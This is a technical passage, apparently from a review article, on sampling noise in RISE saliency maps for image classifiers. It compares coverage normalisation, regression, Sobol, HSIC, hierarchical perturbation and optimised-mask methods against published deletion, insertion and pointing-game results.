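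The documentation gives little help with choosing N. DEEL calls the number of masks and the grid size the most important parameters but gives no rule for setting them. Its defaults are the same in versions 1.0.1 and 1.1.0. Euranova's MUPPET library draws only 800 masks by default, on a 7 × 7 grid. Euranova tells users that more masks generally give a better approximation, which is true but doesn't help them decide when to stop. DIANNA's code contains no convergence test.

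### What applied papers run and report

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* mainly studies four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. Its RISE maps took about 3.2 million forward passes, with 4,000 masks for each of 198 wafers on each network. The paper trains each network with three random seeds and reports how much the results of the other explanation methods vary. Its RISE scores come from one trained copy of each network, without repeated mask draws or an error estimate.

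The paper's main comparison would probably survive such a check. RISE's average deletion scores range from 0.091 to 0.130, while the methods matched to each network score between 0.221 and 0.544. In Sakowicz's experiments with a similar grid and the same number of masks, the deletion score of one photograph typically varied by 0.0175 between runs. If the errors are independent, an average over 198 images would vary by about 0.001. The noise may be different on wafers, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the difference between the methods. The order of the three best RISE scores (0.091, 0.093 and 0.096) is less certain, and the paper treats them as virtually identical.

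Noise matters more in the paper's test of finer grids on photographs of manufactured goods, because the test still used 4,000 masks per image. In the simple model, with an object that covers a quarter of the image, the signal is 3.8 times the noise on the 8 × 8 grid, 1.0 times on the 16 × 16 grid and 0.25 times on the 32 × 32 grid. Matching the 8 × 8 ratio on the 32 × 32 grid would take more than 900,000 masks per image. The paper concludes that the coarse grid alone does not explain RISE's poor scores on these photographs, but a finer grid might have done better with more masks.

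*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 6,000 masks on a 6 × 6 grid with a keep probability of 0.1, so each cell is visible in only about 600 masks. With zero-one masks, coverage error is typically 3.9% of a pixel's value, compared with 1.6% for 4,000 masks at a keep probability of 0.5. Readers need both the number of masks and the keep probability to judge the noise.

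Stalder and colleagues compare RISE with five other methods and report its scores to two decimal places, but they don't give a deviation between runs. By contrast, Petsiuk, Brunke and Sakowicz all repeated their runs in their studies of RISE itself. A handful of papers is too few to show how common it is to leave out the deviation.

A researcher can estimate the error without extra forward passes by splitting a run of 4,000 masks into two maps of 2,000 masks each. Under RISE's standard formula, the average of the two maps is exactly the map that all 4,000 masks would give, and half the difference between them indicates the typical size of the error in that average. One pair gives only a rough estimate at any single pixel, but the differences across the whole map show whether the noise is small compared with the contrast of interest. DIANNA keeps the masks and scores after each run, so its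 users can split a run after it finishes.

### When each forward pass is expensive

With large models and large images, even the usual default numbers of masks are slow to run. If a model takes one second per input and cannot process inputs in parallel, 8,000 masks take 2 hours and 13 minutes. Users may run far fewer. Koprolin and colleagues explained weather forecasts with 32 to 1,024 masks, which at the same speed would take between about half a minute and 17 minutes. With all other settings equal, the noise is 2.8 times as large with 1,024 masks as with 8,000, and about 16 times as large with 32.

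Pathologists face a similar problem with digital slides of tissue, which can contain billions of pixels. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) list the thousands of forward passes per slide among the main practical obstacles to RISE in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. Software usually cuts each slide into small tiles. If a slide has 10,000 tiles and a network processes 600 a second, one pass over the slide takes about 17 seconds, and 4,000 masks take about 18.5 hours.

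Innani and colleagues suggest coarser variants to save time, and recommend that researchers report the number, size and spacing of the masks. Those details would let another laboratory repeat the calculation and estimate its computing time. A pathologist would also need the difference between two runs to know whether a bright patch of tissue would stay bright with new masks.

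## Ways to get a stable map from fewer masks

The noise in a RISE map falls only as 1/√N, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each forward pass. Their methods change the arithmetic that turns scores into a map, spread the masks more evenly, replace RISE's average with another statistic, or fit the masks to the image. Some of these methods estimate the same target map with less noise, but others estimate a different quantity, so their better deletion scores may not come from reduced sampling noise.

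### Correcting for coverage

Coverage normalisation, the remedy that takes the least compute, needs no extra forward passes. It divides each pixel's weighted total by the sum of the pixel's N mask values instead of by Np, which removes the coverage error and leaves the target map unchanged. The 41-fold saving in masks given earlier for scores near 0.9 was calculated from the variance formula, not measured on photographs.

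Two related corrections also bring unimportant pixels close to zero. One subtracts the mean masked score from every masked score before weighting the masks, as Koprolin and colleagues do for weather forecasts. The other subtracts the average score when a pixel is hidden from the average score when it is visible, as the Banzhaf value does. Both estimate a shifted and rescaled version of the map that RISE estimates.

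A model that gives every masked image the same score shows the difference between the formulas. No region matters to such a model, so its map should be flat. In the first run on the four-cell photograph, the four masks showed cells A and D twice, and B and C three times. If every mask had scored 0.9, the maps would be:

| Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RISE | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
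| Divide by actual coverage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Subtract the mean score first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible minus hidden, actual counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible minus hidden, assuming p | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Plain RISE gives cells B and C a value of 1.35, which is too high for an average of scores that never exceed 0.9. Dividing by three, the number of masks that actually showed each cell, gives 0.9. Subtracting the mean turns every score into zero, so the number of masks that showed each cell no longer matters. Both corrections work equally well for smooth masks.

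The last row of the table is the published "debiased" form of RISE. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* introduces it because the range of RISE's values varies widely between images. One RISE map in the paper runs from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550, so no fixed threshold separates important pixels from irrelevant ones. The debiased form is meant to estimate the visible-minus-hidden difference, which is zero for an irrelevant pixel. It replaces the weight m/p in RISE's formula with (m − p) / (p(1 − p)), where m is the mask's value at the pixel.

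This weight uses the keep probability p instead of the actual coverage, so a constant score gives a flat map only on average over many runs. Expanding the formula shows how little it changes:

debiased map = (plain map − mean masked score) / (1 − p)

The formula subtracts the same number from every pixel's value and divides them all by the same number. This keeps the pixels in the same order, so the deletion, insertion and pointing results don't change. The correlation between two runs doesn't change either. With the actual scores from the first run, the debiased values are 0.50 for the dog's head and 0.80 for the grass in cell C, so the grass still ranks first. Visible minus hidden, calculated with actual counts, gives 0.50 for the head and 0.40 for the grass, so the head ranks above the grass.

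The paper evaluates the debiasing visually, on ImageNet photographs with 8,000 masks, and reports that background regions came out close to zero. Its numerical tests cover a further variant, MC-RISE, which masks regions with five colours to show which colours matter. On an ImageNet version of the deletion test that removes pixels by painting them the most damaging colour, MC-RISE scored 0.0980 against RISE's 0.1046, an improvement that debiasing alone can't have caused.

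At least one software library, xaitk-saliency, implements the debiased form. Its scoring function, *RISEScoring*, applies debiasing only if the user supplies a probability, but the packaged version, *RISEStack*, applies it by default. The library's tutorial *Network Interpretability of Lung X-rays* turns debiasing off and uses 1,000 masks, an 8 × 8 grid, p = 0.5 and a fixed seed to explain a chest X-ray classifier.

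In the simple model from the theory section, an object covering a quarter of the image has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.9 with those settings. Published debiasing leaves that ratio at about 1.9. Dividing by actual coverage raises it to 5.6, not far below the 6.9 that the plain estimate reaches with TorchRay's 8,000 masks on a 7 × 7 grid.

### Regression on the masks

Coverage normalisation leaves the other part of the noise, the score spread. Regression can remove some of it. LIME and the related method KernelSHAP fit a linear model to the masked scores, with one term for each of d patches:

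score ≈ b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b_d m_d

Here m₁ is 1 if a mask shows the first patch and 0 if the mask hides it, and likewise for the other patches. The coefficient b₁ is the importance of the first patch.

If the masks that show a patch of grass happen to show the dog's head more often than the other masks do, the average score for the grass comes out too high. A regression estimates the effect of the head at the same time and subtracts it from the grass's score. The remaining noise comes only from the part of the score that the linear model cannot explain.

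If the cells are independent and the regression gives every mask equal weight, its coefficients estimate the visible-minus-hidden differences, which are a shifted and rescaled version of the map RISE estimates. With many more masks than cells, the variance of each coefficient is roughly the variance of the visible-minus-hidden estimate multiplied by the share of the score's variance that the linear model leaves unexplained. On the four-cell photograph, a linear model explains 99% of the score's variance. After 100 masks, the standard error for a patch of grass is about 0.070 with visible minus hidden and 0.007 with regression.

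The scores in that example are invented and almost additive. If a linear model explains only half the variance for a real classifier, regression halves the number of masks needed. If cells don't interact at all, as in the simple model from the theory section, 50 suitably chosen masks would give the exact coefficients for 49 cells, whereas the coverage-normalised average needs 216 masks for a signal three times the noise.

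LIME and KernelSHAP weight masks unequally, which changes what they estimate. LIME gives more weight to masked copies that resemble the full image. KernelSHAP chooses its weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, another way of dividing a total among the players in a cooperative game. On a 49-patch image, its usual sampling scheme draws masks with exactly one visible patch 12.5 times as often as masks with exactly 24. Covert and colleagues list a different summary for each method: the mean score when a feature is included for RISE, an additive model for LIME and the Shapley value for KernelSHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that some forms of weighted regression compute the same quantity as the exact Shapley value. An estimate of that quantity from a finite sample of masks is still noisy.

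The results described earlier on LIME's run-to-run stability don't show how it compares with RISE, and they apply only when the patches are fixed. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* cites work in which the explanation changed with how the image was divided into patches, a problem that more masks would not solve.

### Pairs and balanced designs

A program can also prevent uneven coverage when it draws the masks. At p = 0.5, it can pair each mask with its opposite, which shows what the first one hid. Every pixel then has an average visibility of exactly one half, and the coverage error is zero even under RISE's standard formula.

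Pairing has a cost, though. If the score is additive, the scores of a mask and its opposite always add up to the same total. Once that total is known, the second forward pass reveals nothing new. For a patch of grass in the four-cell photograph, the standard errors of the visible-minus-hidden difference after 100 forward passes are:

| Procedure | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Independent masks, published debiased formula | 0.114 |
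| 50 pairs of opposite masks | 0.099 |
| Independent masks, actual coverage | 0.070 |
| Independent masks, regression | 0.007 |

Pairs of opposite masks work better than independent masks with the uncorrected formula, but worse than independent masks with the corrected one. They are more useful with regression, because subtracting one opposite score from the other cancels every effect that involves exactly two cells. In this photograph, cells interact only two at a time, so four suitable pairs of masks (eight masks) would give the exact differences. A real classifier also has interactions among three or more cells, and pairing doubles the variance from some of these instead of cancelling it.

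A balanced design avoids the drawback of pairing. For each cell, the program shuffles a list with equal numbers of ones and zeros. The first entries of all the lists form the first mask, the second entries form the second mask, and so on. Each cell is visible in exactly half the masks, but no mask determines another. Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way to spread points evenly along every dimension, gives the same balance if the program rounds the values to 0 or 1. For RISE's average, balance mainly removes the coverage error, and dividing by actual coverage removes it just as well.

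### Sobol attribution

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) change both the masks and the statistic in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They take their masks from a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points designed to fill a space more evenly than random points. Engineers and physicists use the same tools to find which inputs cause most of the variation in a simulation's output.

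1. The program takes two sets of 32 masks from the sequence. Each mask has 11 × 11 = 121 cells, with values anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. For each cell, it copies the first set and changes only that cell, to the value it has in the second set.
3. It runs the model on both sets and all the copies, which takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 forward passes.
4. For each cell, it averages the squared difference between the score of each original mask and that of its altered copy. It divides the result by twice the variance of the scores.

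A cell's total Sobol index is the share of the score's variance that involves that cell, alone or in combination with others. It is estimated by comparing pairs of masks that differ only in that cell. A cell that never affects the score therefore gets exactly zero after any number of masks, while RISE would still give it a noisy value. For cells that do affect the score, the index is an average over only 32 comparisons, so it still has sampling noise.

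The index also measures a different quantity from the one RISE estimates. Squaring removes the sign, so a region that lowers the score for "dog" can look as important as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version, which hides each cell one at a time, with the rest of the image visible, to see whether the score falls or rises.

They compared Sobol attribution with RISE at 8,000 masks. The pointing game used two collections of everyday photographs, and the deletion test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

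| Test | Network | RISE | Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, VOC (%) | ResNet50 | 86.4 | 89.6 |
| Pointing game, VOC (%) | VGG16 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Pointing game, COCO (%) | ResNet50 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| Pointing game, COCO (%) | VGG16 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50V2 | 0.127 | 0.121 |
| Deletion | VGG16 | 0.121 | 0.109 |
| Time per map on a P100 | ResNet50 | 13.2 s | 6.4 s |

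Both methods ran about 600 forward passes a second, so Sobol attribution saved time only by making fewer passes. On ResNet50V2, its deletion score with only 1,968 passes was 0.123, already better than RISE's 0.127, and it stopped improving at about 2,500. With 492 passes, the score was 0.151, which Fel and colleagues call competitive, but it is clearly worse than RISE's.

These scores don't show that Sobol attribution has less sampling noise, because the grid, the masks and the statistic all differ from RISE's. A comparison within the paper suggests that the statistic strongly affects the score. On ResNet50V2, the first-order Sobol index, which leaves out interactions between cells, scored 0.170 and the total index scored 0.121. This gap is eight times the gap between RISE and the total index. Sampling noise may account for part of this gap, since the first-order estimate is often a small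 difference between two large numbers.

Fel and colleagues also measured convergence more directly, by comparing short runs of each method on 500 photographs with a 10,000-pass run of the same method. This time, both methods used 7 × 7 grids. After 1,000 passes, the rank correlation with the long run was 0.80 for Sobol attribution and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000 passes, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.73, respectively.

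This is better evidence of lower noise, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. If a short run's masks are part of the long run, the two maps share some errors. Even two maps of pure noise would then have a correlation of about √0.7, or 0.84, at 7,000 of 10,000 passes. RISE's 0.73 is below that level, so its short and long runs probably used separate masks. A Sobol sequence produces the same points every time unless the program scrambles them or skips some, so the runs of Sobol attribution may have overlapped. Runs with independently scrambled sequences would show how large the advantage is.

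RISE was also at a disadvantage because its standard formula includes coverage error. Testing against coverage-normalised RISE would show how much of the gain requires new masks and a new statistic, and how much normalisation alone would provide.

### HSIC attribution

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which needs fewer passes than the Sobol indices. HSIC measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. With suitable settings, it is zero only if they are independent.

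For each cell of a 7 × 7 grid, the method uses HSIC to compare pairs of masks. The score depends on the cell if masks that treat it the same way tend to have more similar scores than masks that treat it differently. When cells are either visible or hidden, this compares the whole distribution of scores in the two cases, whereas RISE compares only the averages. For example, if hiding a cell made a model's scores swing between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5, HSIC would detect the change even though the average stayed near 0.5.

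Novello and colleagues draw the masks by Latin hypercube sampling and use 764 of them for an "efficient" version and 1,536 for an "accurate" one. Comparing all pairs takes little time next to running the model. They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and timed it with ResNet50 on a newer GPU, a Quadro RTX 8000:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|
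| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.48 s |
| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.10 s |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 s |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 s |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 s |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 s |

The efficient version runs 8.8 times as fast as RISE, and the accurate version 5.1 times as fast. RISE's running time is consistent with about 8,000 masks, in which case the efficient version would use about a tenth as many forward passes as RISE and the accurate version about a fifth.

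RISE may not need 8,000 passes to produce a map of similar quality. In Sakowicz's experiments, averaged over several settings, most of the improvement in RISE's scores came within the first 1,000 masks. Comparing HSIC at 764 passes with RISE at 8,000 therefore overstates how many passes the new statistic saves. A fairer test would give both methods 764 passes.

The paper's theoretical argument doesn't establish an advantage over RISE either. Novello and colleagues point out that for an error proportional to 1/√n, HSIC needs n forward passes and the Sobol indices need n × (d + 2), where d is the number of cells. With 49 cells, that is 51 times as many. But RISE's error also falls as 1/√n with n passes. The comparison doesn't show whether HSIC or RISE has the larger error at a given n, and their errors are in different units.

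Novello and colleagues also tested convergence on 100 photographs and found that HSIC approached its own 13,000-pass map much faster than RISE and Sobol attribution approached theirs. As in the earlier test, each method was compared with its own map, so the result shows how quickly each method settles, not how close each comes to a common answer.

HSIC maps can also look cleaner than they are. For small effects, the statistic behaves roughly like the square of the visible-minus-hidden difference in scores. Suppose this difference is 0.30 for an object and typically 0.03 for the background, from noise alone. The object stands out by a factor of 10 before squaring and 100 after, although squaring adds no information and leaves the cells in the same order of strength.

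On all four networks in the paper, HSIC beat RISE on the deletion test of fidelity but lost on the insertion test. Novello and colleagues suggest that more spread-out maps, like RISE's, score better on insertion and sharper ones score better on deletion. But both tests use only the order of the pixels, so spread alone can't explain the result. The two methods must also rank the pixels differently.

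The pattern reversed with the object detector YOLOv4. On 1,000 photographs, D-RISE, the version of RISE for detectors, did better than HSIC on deletion (0.074 against 0.088), while HSIC did better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634). HSIC took 34 seconds per image, and D-RISE took 155 seconds with 5,000 masks.

One set of HSIC masks can also show which pairs of cells matter jointly. In a photograph of a puma, the most important pair covered the whiskers on either side of the face and scored 9.2, while the most important single cell, around an eye and the forehead, scored 8.2. But a 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells, and the highest of that many noisy scores will usually be above its true value, so it helps to check that the same pair ranks first with fresh masks.

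### Hierarchical perturbation

Random masking uses many forward passes on regions that don't matter. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) proposes hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), which uses the first results to choose which regions to mask next.

HiPe starts by hiding large, overlapping blocks one at a time, filling each with its own average colour. It adds any drop in the score to the map at that block. It then finds the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest values, discards regions that lie entirely below it, and divides the rest into smaller blocks. It repeats these steps until the blocks reach a minimum size or no region is left.

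For a 224 × 224 image, the published formulas give 49 blocks in the first round and at most 225 and 961 in the next two, so HiPe would need fewer than 1,300 forward passes even if it never discarded anything. On an RTX 2060 GPU, it took about 0.95 seconds per map, compared with 24 to 26 seconds for RISE with 8,000 masks. At RISE's speed, 0.95 seconds is enough for roughly 300 passes.

HiPe has no random elements, so repeated runs give the same map and the sampling noise is zero. Other errors remain, and they are harder to notice because they also repeat. If a small but important feature causes only a modest drop in the first round, HiPe may discard its region, and rerunning HiPe won't bring the feature back.

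HiPe also measures something different from RISE, namely how much the score drops when one block is hidden in an otherwise complete image. As Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, HiPe can't detect features whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, which RISE can detect with enough masks. In the earlier example of four goldfish, the model returns 0.9 as long as any fish is visible. Unless a single block covers all four, hiding a block never lowers the score, and HiPe's map stays blank. RISE's map still distinguishes the fish from the background.

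Cooper and colleagues show a case where HiPe locates a bright spot better than RISE does with 8,000 masks. The model in that case only adds up the pixel values, so its inputs never interact, which is ideal for hiding one block at a time.

Results on real photographs with ResNet50 were mixed. The pointing results for RISE are the ones Petsiuk and colleagues published, and the fidelity tests used 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

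| Test | RISE | HiPe |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, COCO (%) | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| Pointing game, VOC (%) | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Insertion, COCO (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Insertion, VOC | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Deletion, COCO (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Deletion, VOC | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Cooper and colleagues attribute RISE's lower insertion scores to its randomness, but they did not test this by repeating RISE or adding masks. Randomness also wouldn't explain why RISE did better on deletion. The difference in targets is a more likely cause of both results. For very large images, HiPe's speed may still be a reason to choose it. Cooper and colleagues applied it to a network that outlines immune cells on biopsy slides, where they considered other perturbation methods too slow.

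### Masks from the model itself

A program can also adapt random masks to the image. IASSA, which *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* describes as an extension of RISE, draws new masks using the previous saliency map and an attention map. Concentrating on promising regions can reduce wasted passes, but some cells are then visible more often than others, and the surroundings of each cell change from round to round. Unless the program corrects for the new probabilities, the average approaches a different saliency map than it would under the original ones.

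Other methods take their masks from inside the network. Score-CAM uses the activation maps of a convolutional layer, which show where in the image each of the layer's learned features responds. It enlarges each map and uses it as a mask. The last convolutional layer has 512 maps in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50, so the network's design sets the number of forward passes. Vision transformers divide an image into small patches called tokens, and a program can group tokens with similar internal representations and mask each group.

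Masks built from the activations of one of the model's layers follow the outlines of objects more closely than square cells do. If no step in building them is random, the map has no sampling noise. However, the user needs access to the model's internals. The masks also contain only patterns that the chosen layer represents, so changing the layer changes what the map estimates.

### Why a better score doesn't prove lower noise

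The four-cell photograph shows how different these quantities are even when no sampling noise is left. With zero-one masks, the exact values are:

| Quantity | Head | Body | Each patch of grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.775 | 0.575 | 0.475 |
| Visible minus hidden | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Drop when only this cell is hidden | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

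The Shapley values match the visible-minus-hidden differences here only because no more than two cells interact. All five maps rank the head first and the body second, so they all get a deletion score of 0.225. On a photograph where the methods give different orders, the scores would differ too, again without sampling noise.

Published scores also depend on details that have little to do with the method. RISE's deletion score with VGG16 is 0.121 in Fel and colleagues' Sobol paper and 0.106 in Novello and colleagues' HSIC paper, which share an author. That difference of 0.015 is larger than the margin by which either paper's new method beat RISE. The HSIC paper also reports exactly the same Sobol deletion scores on four networks as the Sobol paper, although one test used 1,000 photographs and the other 2,000. Novello and colleagues may have copied the earlier figures, in which case the Sobol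 and RISE scores in their table come from different test conditions.

Measuring noise requires several runs of each method, with fresh masks each time and the same number of forward passes for every method. Each method's spread between runs must then be divided by the contrast in its own map, because a Sobol index of 0.13 and a RISE value of 0.575 are not on the same scale. The methods tested should include coverage-normalised RISE, since it needs no extra forward passes.

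A user who wants to estimate the same quantity as RISE can start by dividing by actual coverage, which works on any stored set of masks and scores. If the maps still differ too much between runs, the user can then try an equally weighted regression on the same zero-one cells. This regression needs a fixed grid, so it can't use RISE's random offsets.

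## How random masks compare with optimised masks

A program can search for the one mask that changes the model's score the most, instead of averaging thousands of random masks. It usually starts with the whole image visible, calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each mask value, adjusts the values, and repeats. The final mask is the saliency map. Because this method doesn't average over random masks, it avoids the sampling noise described so far. But the search usually needs the model's gradients, and it can end at a poor mask.

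### The weights decide how much to hide

Fong and Vedaldi introduced the best-known version in 2017 and called it meaningful perturbation. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, give its objective in a form equivalent to this one, where M is the mask, I the image, A the baseline image and f the model's output for the class:

minimise f(I⊙M + A⊙(1 − M)) + λ₁ · Σ(1 − M) + λ₂ · TV(M)

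The first term is the score of the masked image, which the search lowers. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total amount of the image that the mask hides. Without it, the search could lower the score by hiding everything. The third term, total variation (TV), adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and so penalises ragged masks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms. A reverse version of the objective keeps the score high while showing as little of the image as possible.

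The four-cell photograph shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the mask contains only zeros and ones, and ignore the smoothness term. Hiding nothing gives an objective of 1.0, the score of the full image. Hiding the head gives 0.3 + λ₁, hiding the head and body gives 0.1 + 2λ₁, and hiding a patch of grass as well gives 3λ₁. The best mask is therefore:

| Sparsity weight λ₁ | Cells hidden by the best mask |
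|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | Head |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Head and body |
| Below 0.1 | Head, body and one patch of grass |

In the last row, either patch of grass is sufficient, so two different masks are equally good and a longer search gives no reason to prefer one. RISE has no such weights, but its keep probability and grid also affect the result.

### Fixing the area instead

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the score, the hidden area and the smoothness have no common unit, so the meaning of any particular choice of weights is unclear. They fix the area instead. For a chosen fraction a of the image, they look for the smooth mask that shows only that much and gives the highest score:

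m_a = the mask m that maximises f(I ⊗ m), among smooth masks with visible area a

Here ⊗ means blurring each pixel by an amount that depends on the mask's value there. To enforce the area, the program sorts all the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros and ones whose share of ones equals the required area. It penalises the squared difference heavily, which also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. To keep the mask smooth, it builds the mask from soft-edged discs centred on the points of a coarser grid.

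Fong and colleagues make masks for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The extremal perturbation is the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen level, which in their experiments is usually the score of the full image. In the four-cell photograph, the best single cell is the head, with a score of 0.6, and the best pair is the head and body, with 0.9. Reaching 0.9 therefore takes two cells, while reaching 1.0 takes all four. The user no longer has to choose λ₁ but still has to choose this level.

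By definition, no mask smaller than the extremal perturbation reaches the required score. In practice, this holds only if the search finds the best mask of each size, which a gradient search can't guarantee. Fong and colleagues report that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rose consistently with mask area up to the extremal perturbation. This is mild evidence that the searches rarely got stuck, because a badly failed search would often break this pattern. However, an image fits the pattern automatically if a mask area of 5% or 10% is enough, since there are then no two smaller areas to compare.

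### Steering with integrated gradients

Qi and colleagues keep the 2017 objective but change the search direction. An ordinary gradient only describes the effect of a small change to the current mask. In the earlier example of four goldfish, the model returns 0.9 as long as any fish is visible. Slightly dimming one fish doesn't change that output, so the gradient is zero and the search doesn't hide any of them.

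Their method, I-GOS, uses integrated gradients, which are averages of the gradients at several points on the way to a fully hidden image. At some of those points, all four fish are dim at once and the score is falling, so the gradients there do identify the fish. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the whole image visible.
2. Multiply the current mask by 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1. Apply each result to a copy of the image with its own random noise, and average the 20 gradients.
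3. Add the gradients of the sparsity and smoothness penalties.
4. Try a large step in the resulting direction, and shorten it until the objective falls by enough.
5. Repeat until the mask settles or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.

Qi and colleagues can't prove that this procedure converges. They never saw it diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a very different mask would be better. The ordinary gradient, used on the same objective at a mask resolution of 28 × 28, ended at a higher (worse) value than I-GOS for all three pairs of weights they tried, for example 0.335 compared with 0.224.

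Khorram, Lawson and Li extended the method in 2021 as iGOS++. It also uses integrated gradients, but it considers both the effect of masking a region and the effect of leaving only that region visible.

### Results in the pointing game

Fong and colleagues compared extremal perturbations with RISE in the pointing game. The table gives the accuracy (%) over all images and over a subset of difficult ones. "Centre" always points to the middle of the image. The RISE and extremal perturbations results are averages over three runs.

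| Images | Network | Centre | Gradient | c-MWP | Grad-CAM | RISE | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, all | VGG16 | 69.6 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| VOC, difficult | VGG16 | 42.4 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| VOC, all | ResNet50 | 69.6 | 72.3 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| VOC, difficult | ResNet50 | 42.4 | 56.8 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| COCO, all | VGG16 | 27.8 | 37.7 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
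| COCO, difficult | VGG16 | 19.5 | 31.4 | 44.3 | 49.0 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| COCO, all | ResNet50 | 27.8 | 35.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 56.5 |
| COCO, difficult | ResNet50 | 19.5 | 29.4 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 51.5 |

Extremal perturbations score 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points higher than RISE in seven of the eight comparisons and 0.1 points lower in the other. RISE's accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.6 points between runs in the original evaluation, so the random choice of masks probably doesn't explain most of these leads.

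Differences between implementations might explain the lead of extremal perturbations over RISE. On VOC with ResNet50, Fong and colleagues report 86.4% for RISE, but Petsiuk and colleagues had published 88.94%, practically the same as the 88.9% for extremal perturbations. Measured against the published RISE results, extremal perturbations never lead by more than about 0.9 points over all images. Grad-CAM, which needs only one forward and one backward pass, beat both methods everywhere except on VOC with VGG16.

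A mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues prepared the optimised masks for this test by adding up the masks for four areas and blurring the sum. They used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller. If RISE kept its usual 7 × 7 grid for both collections, it had no comparable adjustment for object size.

Qi and colleagues ran the same game with VGG16 and found that only RISE beat I-GOS. RISE scored 50.71% on COCO and 87.33% on VOC, and the next best results were 49.62% and 85.81%. They took the RISE figures from the original paper but tested I-GOS on samples of 2,000 images. Samples of that size give a standard error of about 1.1 points on COCO and 0.8 on VOC, so the lead on COCO could be chance.

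### Deletion and insertion at each resolution

The optimised masks score better on the deletion and insertion tests. Qi and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and made the RISE maps from 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG19, all with 7 × 7 cells. Each entry gives the deletion score (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better).

| Network | Map resolution | I-GOS | Meaningful perturbation | RISE |
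|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 224 × 224 | 0.042 / 0.585 | 0.047 / 0.496 | 0.120 / 0.564 |
| ResNet50 | 112 × 112 | 0.070 / 0.594 | 0.075 / 0.509 | – |
| ResNet50 | 28 × 28 | 0.106 / 0.599 | 0.115 / 0.556 | – |
| ResNet50 | 14 × 14 | 0.139 / 0.639 | 0.156 / 0.596 | – |
| ResNet50 | 7 × 7 | 0.161 / 0.663 | 0.226 / 0.600 | – |
| VGG19 | 224 × 224 | 0.034 / 0.525 | 0.048 / 0.416 | 0.108 / 0.514 |
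| VGG19 | 112 × 112 | 0.061 / 0.515 | 0.073 / 0.438 | – |
| VGG19 | 28 × 28 | 0.090 / 0.570 | 0.106 / 0.534 | – |
| VGG19 | 14 × 14 | 0.121 / 0.639 | 0.175 / 0.565 | – |

At 224 × 224, the deletion score of I-GOS is about a third of RISE's. Its insertion score is higher than RISE's by only 0.021 with ResNet50 and 0.011 with VGG19. The deletion result is less informative, because I-GOS's search directly lowers nearly the same quantity that the deletion test measures. The search and the test both replace the chosen pixels with the same blurred baseline and record how far the model's score falls. Meaningful perturbation also has a low deletion score, less than half of RISE's, but its insertion scores are clearly worse.

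RISE and I-GOS also differ in resolution. RISE's 32-pixel cells limit the detail in its 224 × 224 map, while I-GOS at 224 × 224 adjusts each of the 50,176 mask values individually. The 7 × 7 version of I-GOS has a worse deletion score than RISE (0.161 against 0.120) but a better insertion score (0.663 against 0.564).

The comparison between the 7 × 7 mask and the RISE map is unfair to both methods because the test changes whole 32-pixel blocks for the mask and much smaller groups of pixels for the map. Qi and colleagues note that larger blocks raise the insertion score by revealing more context at once. It would be fairer to average the RISE map over the same blocks before testing it.

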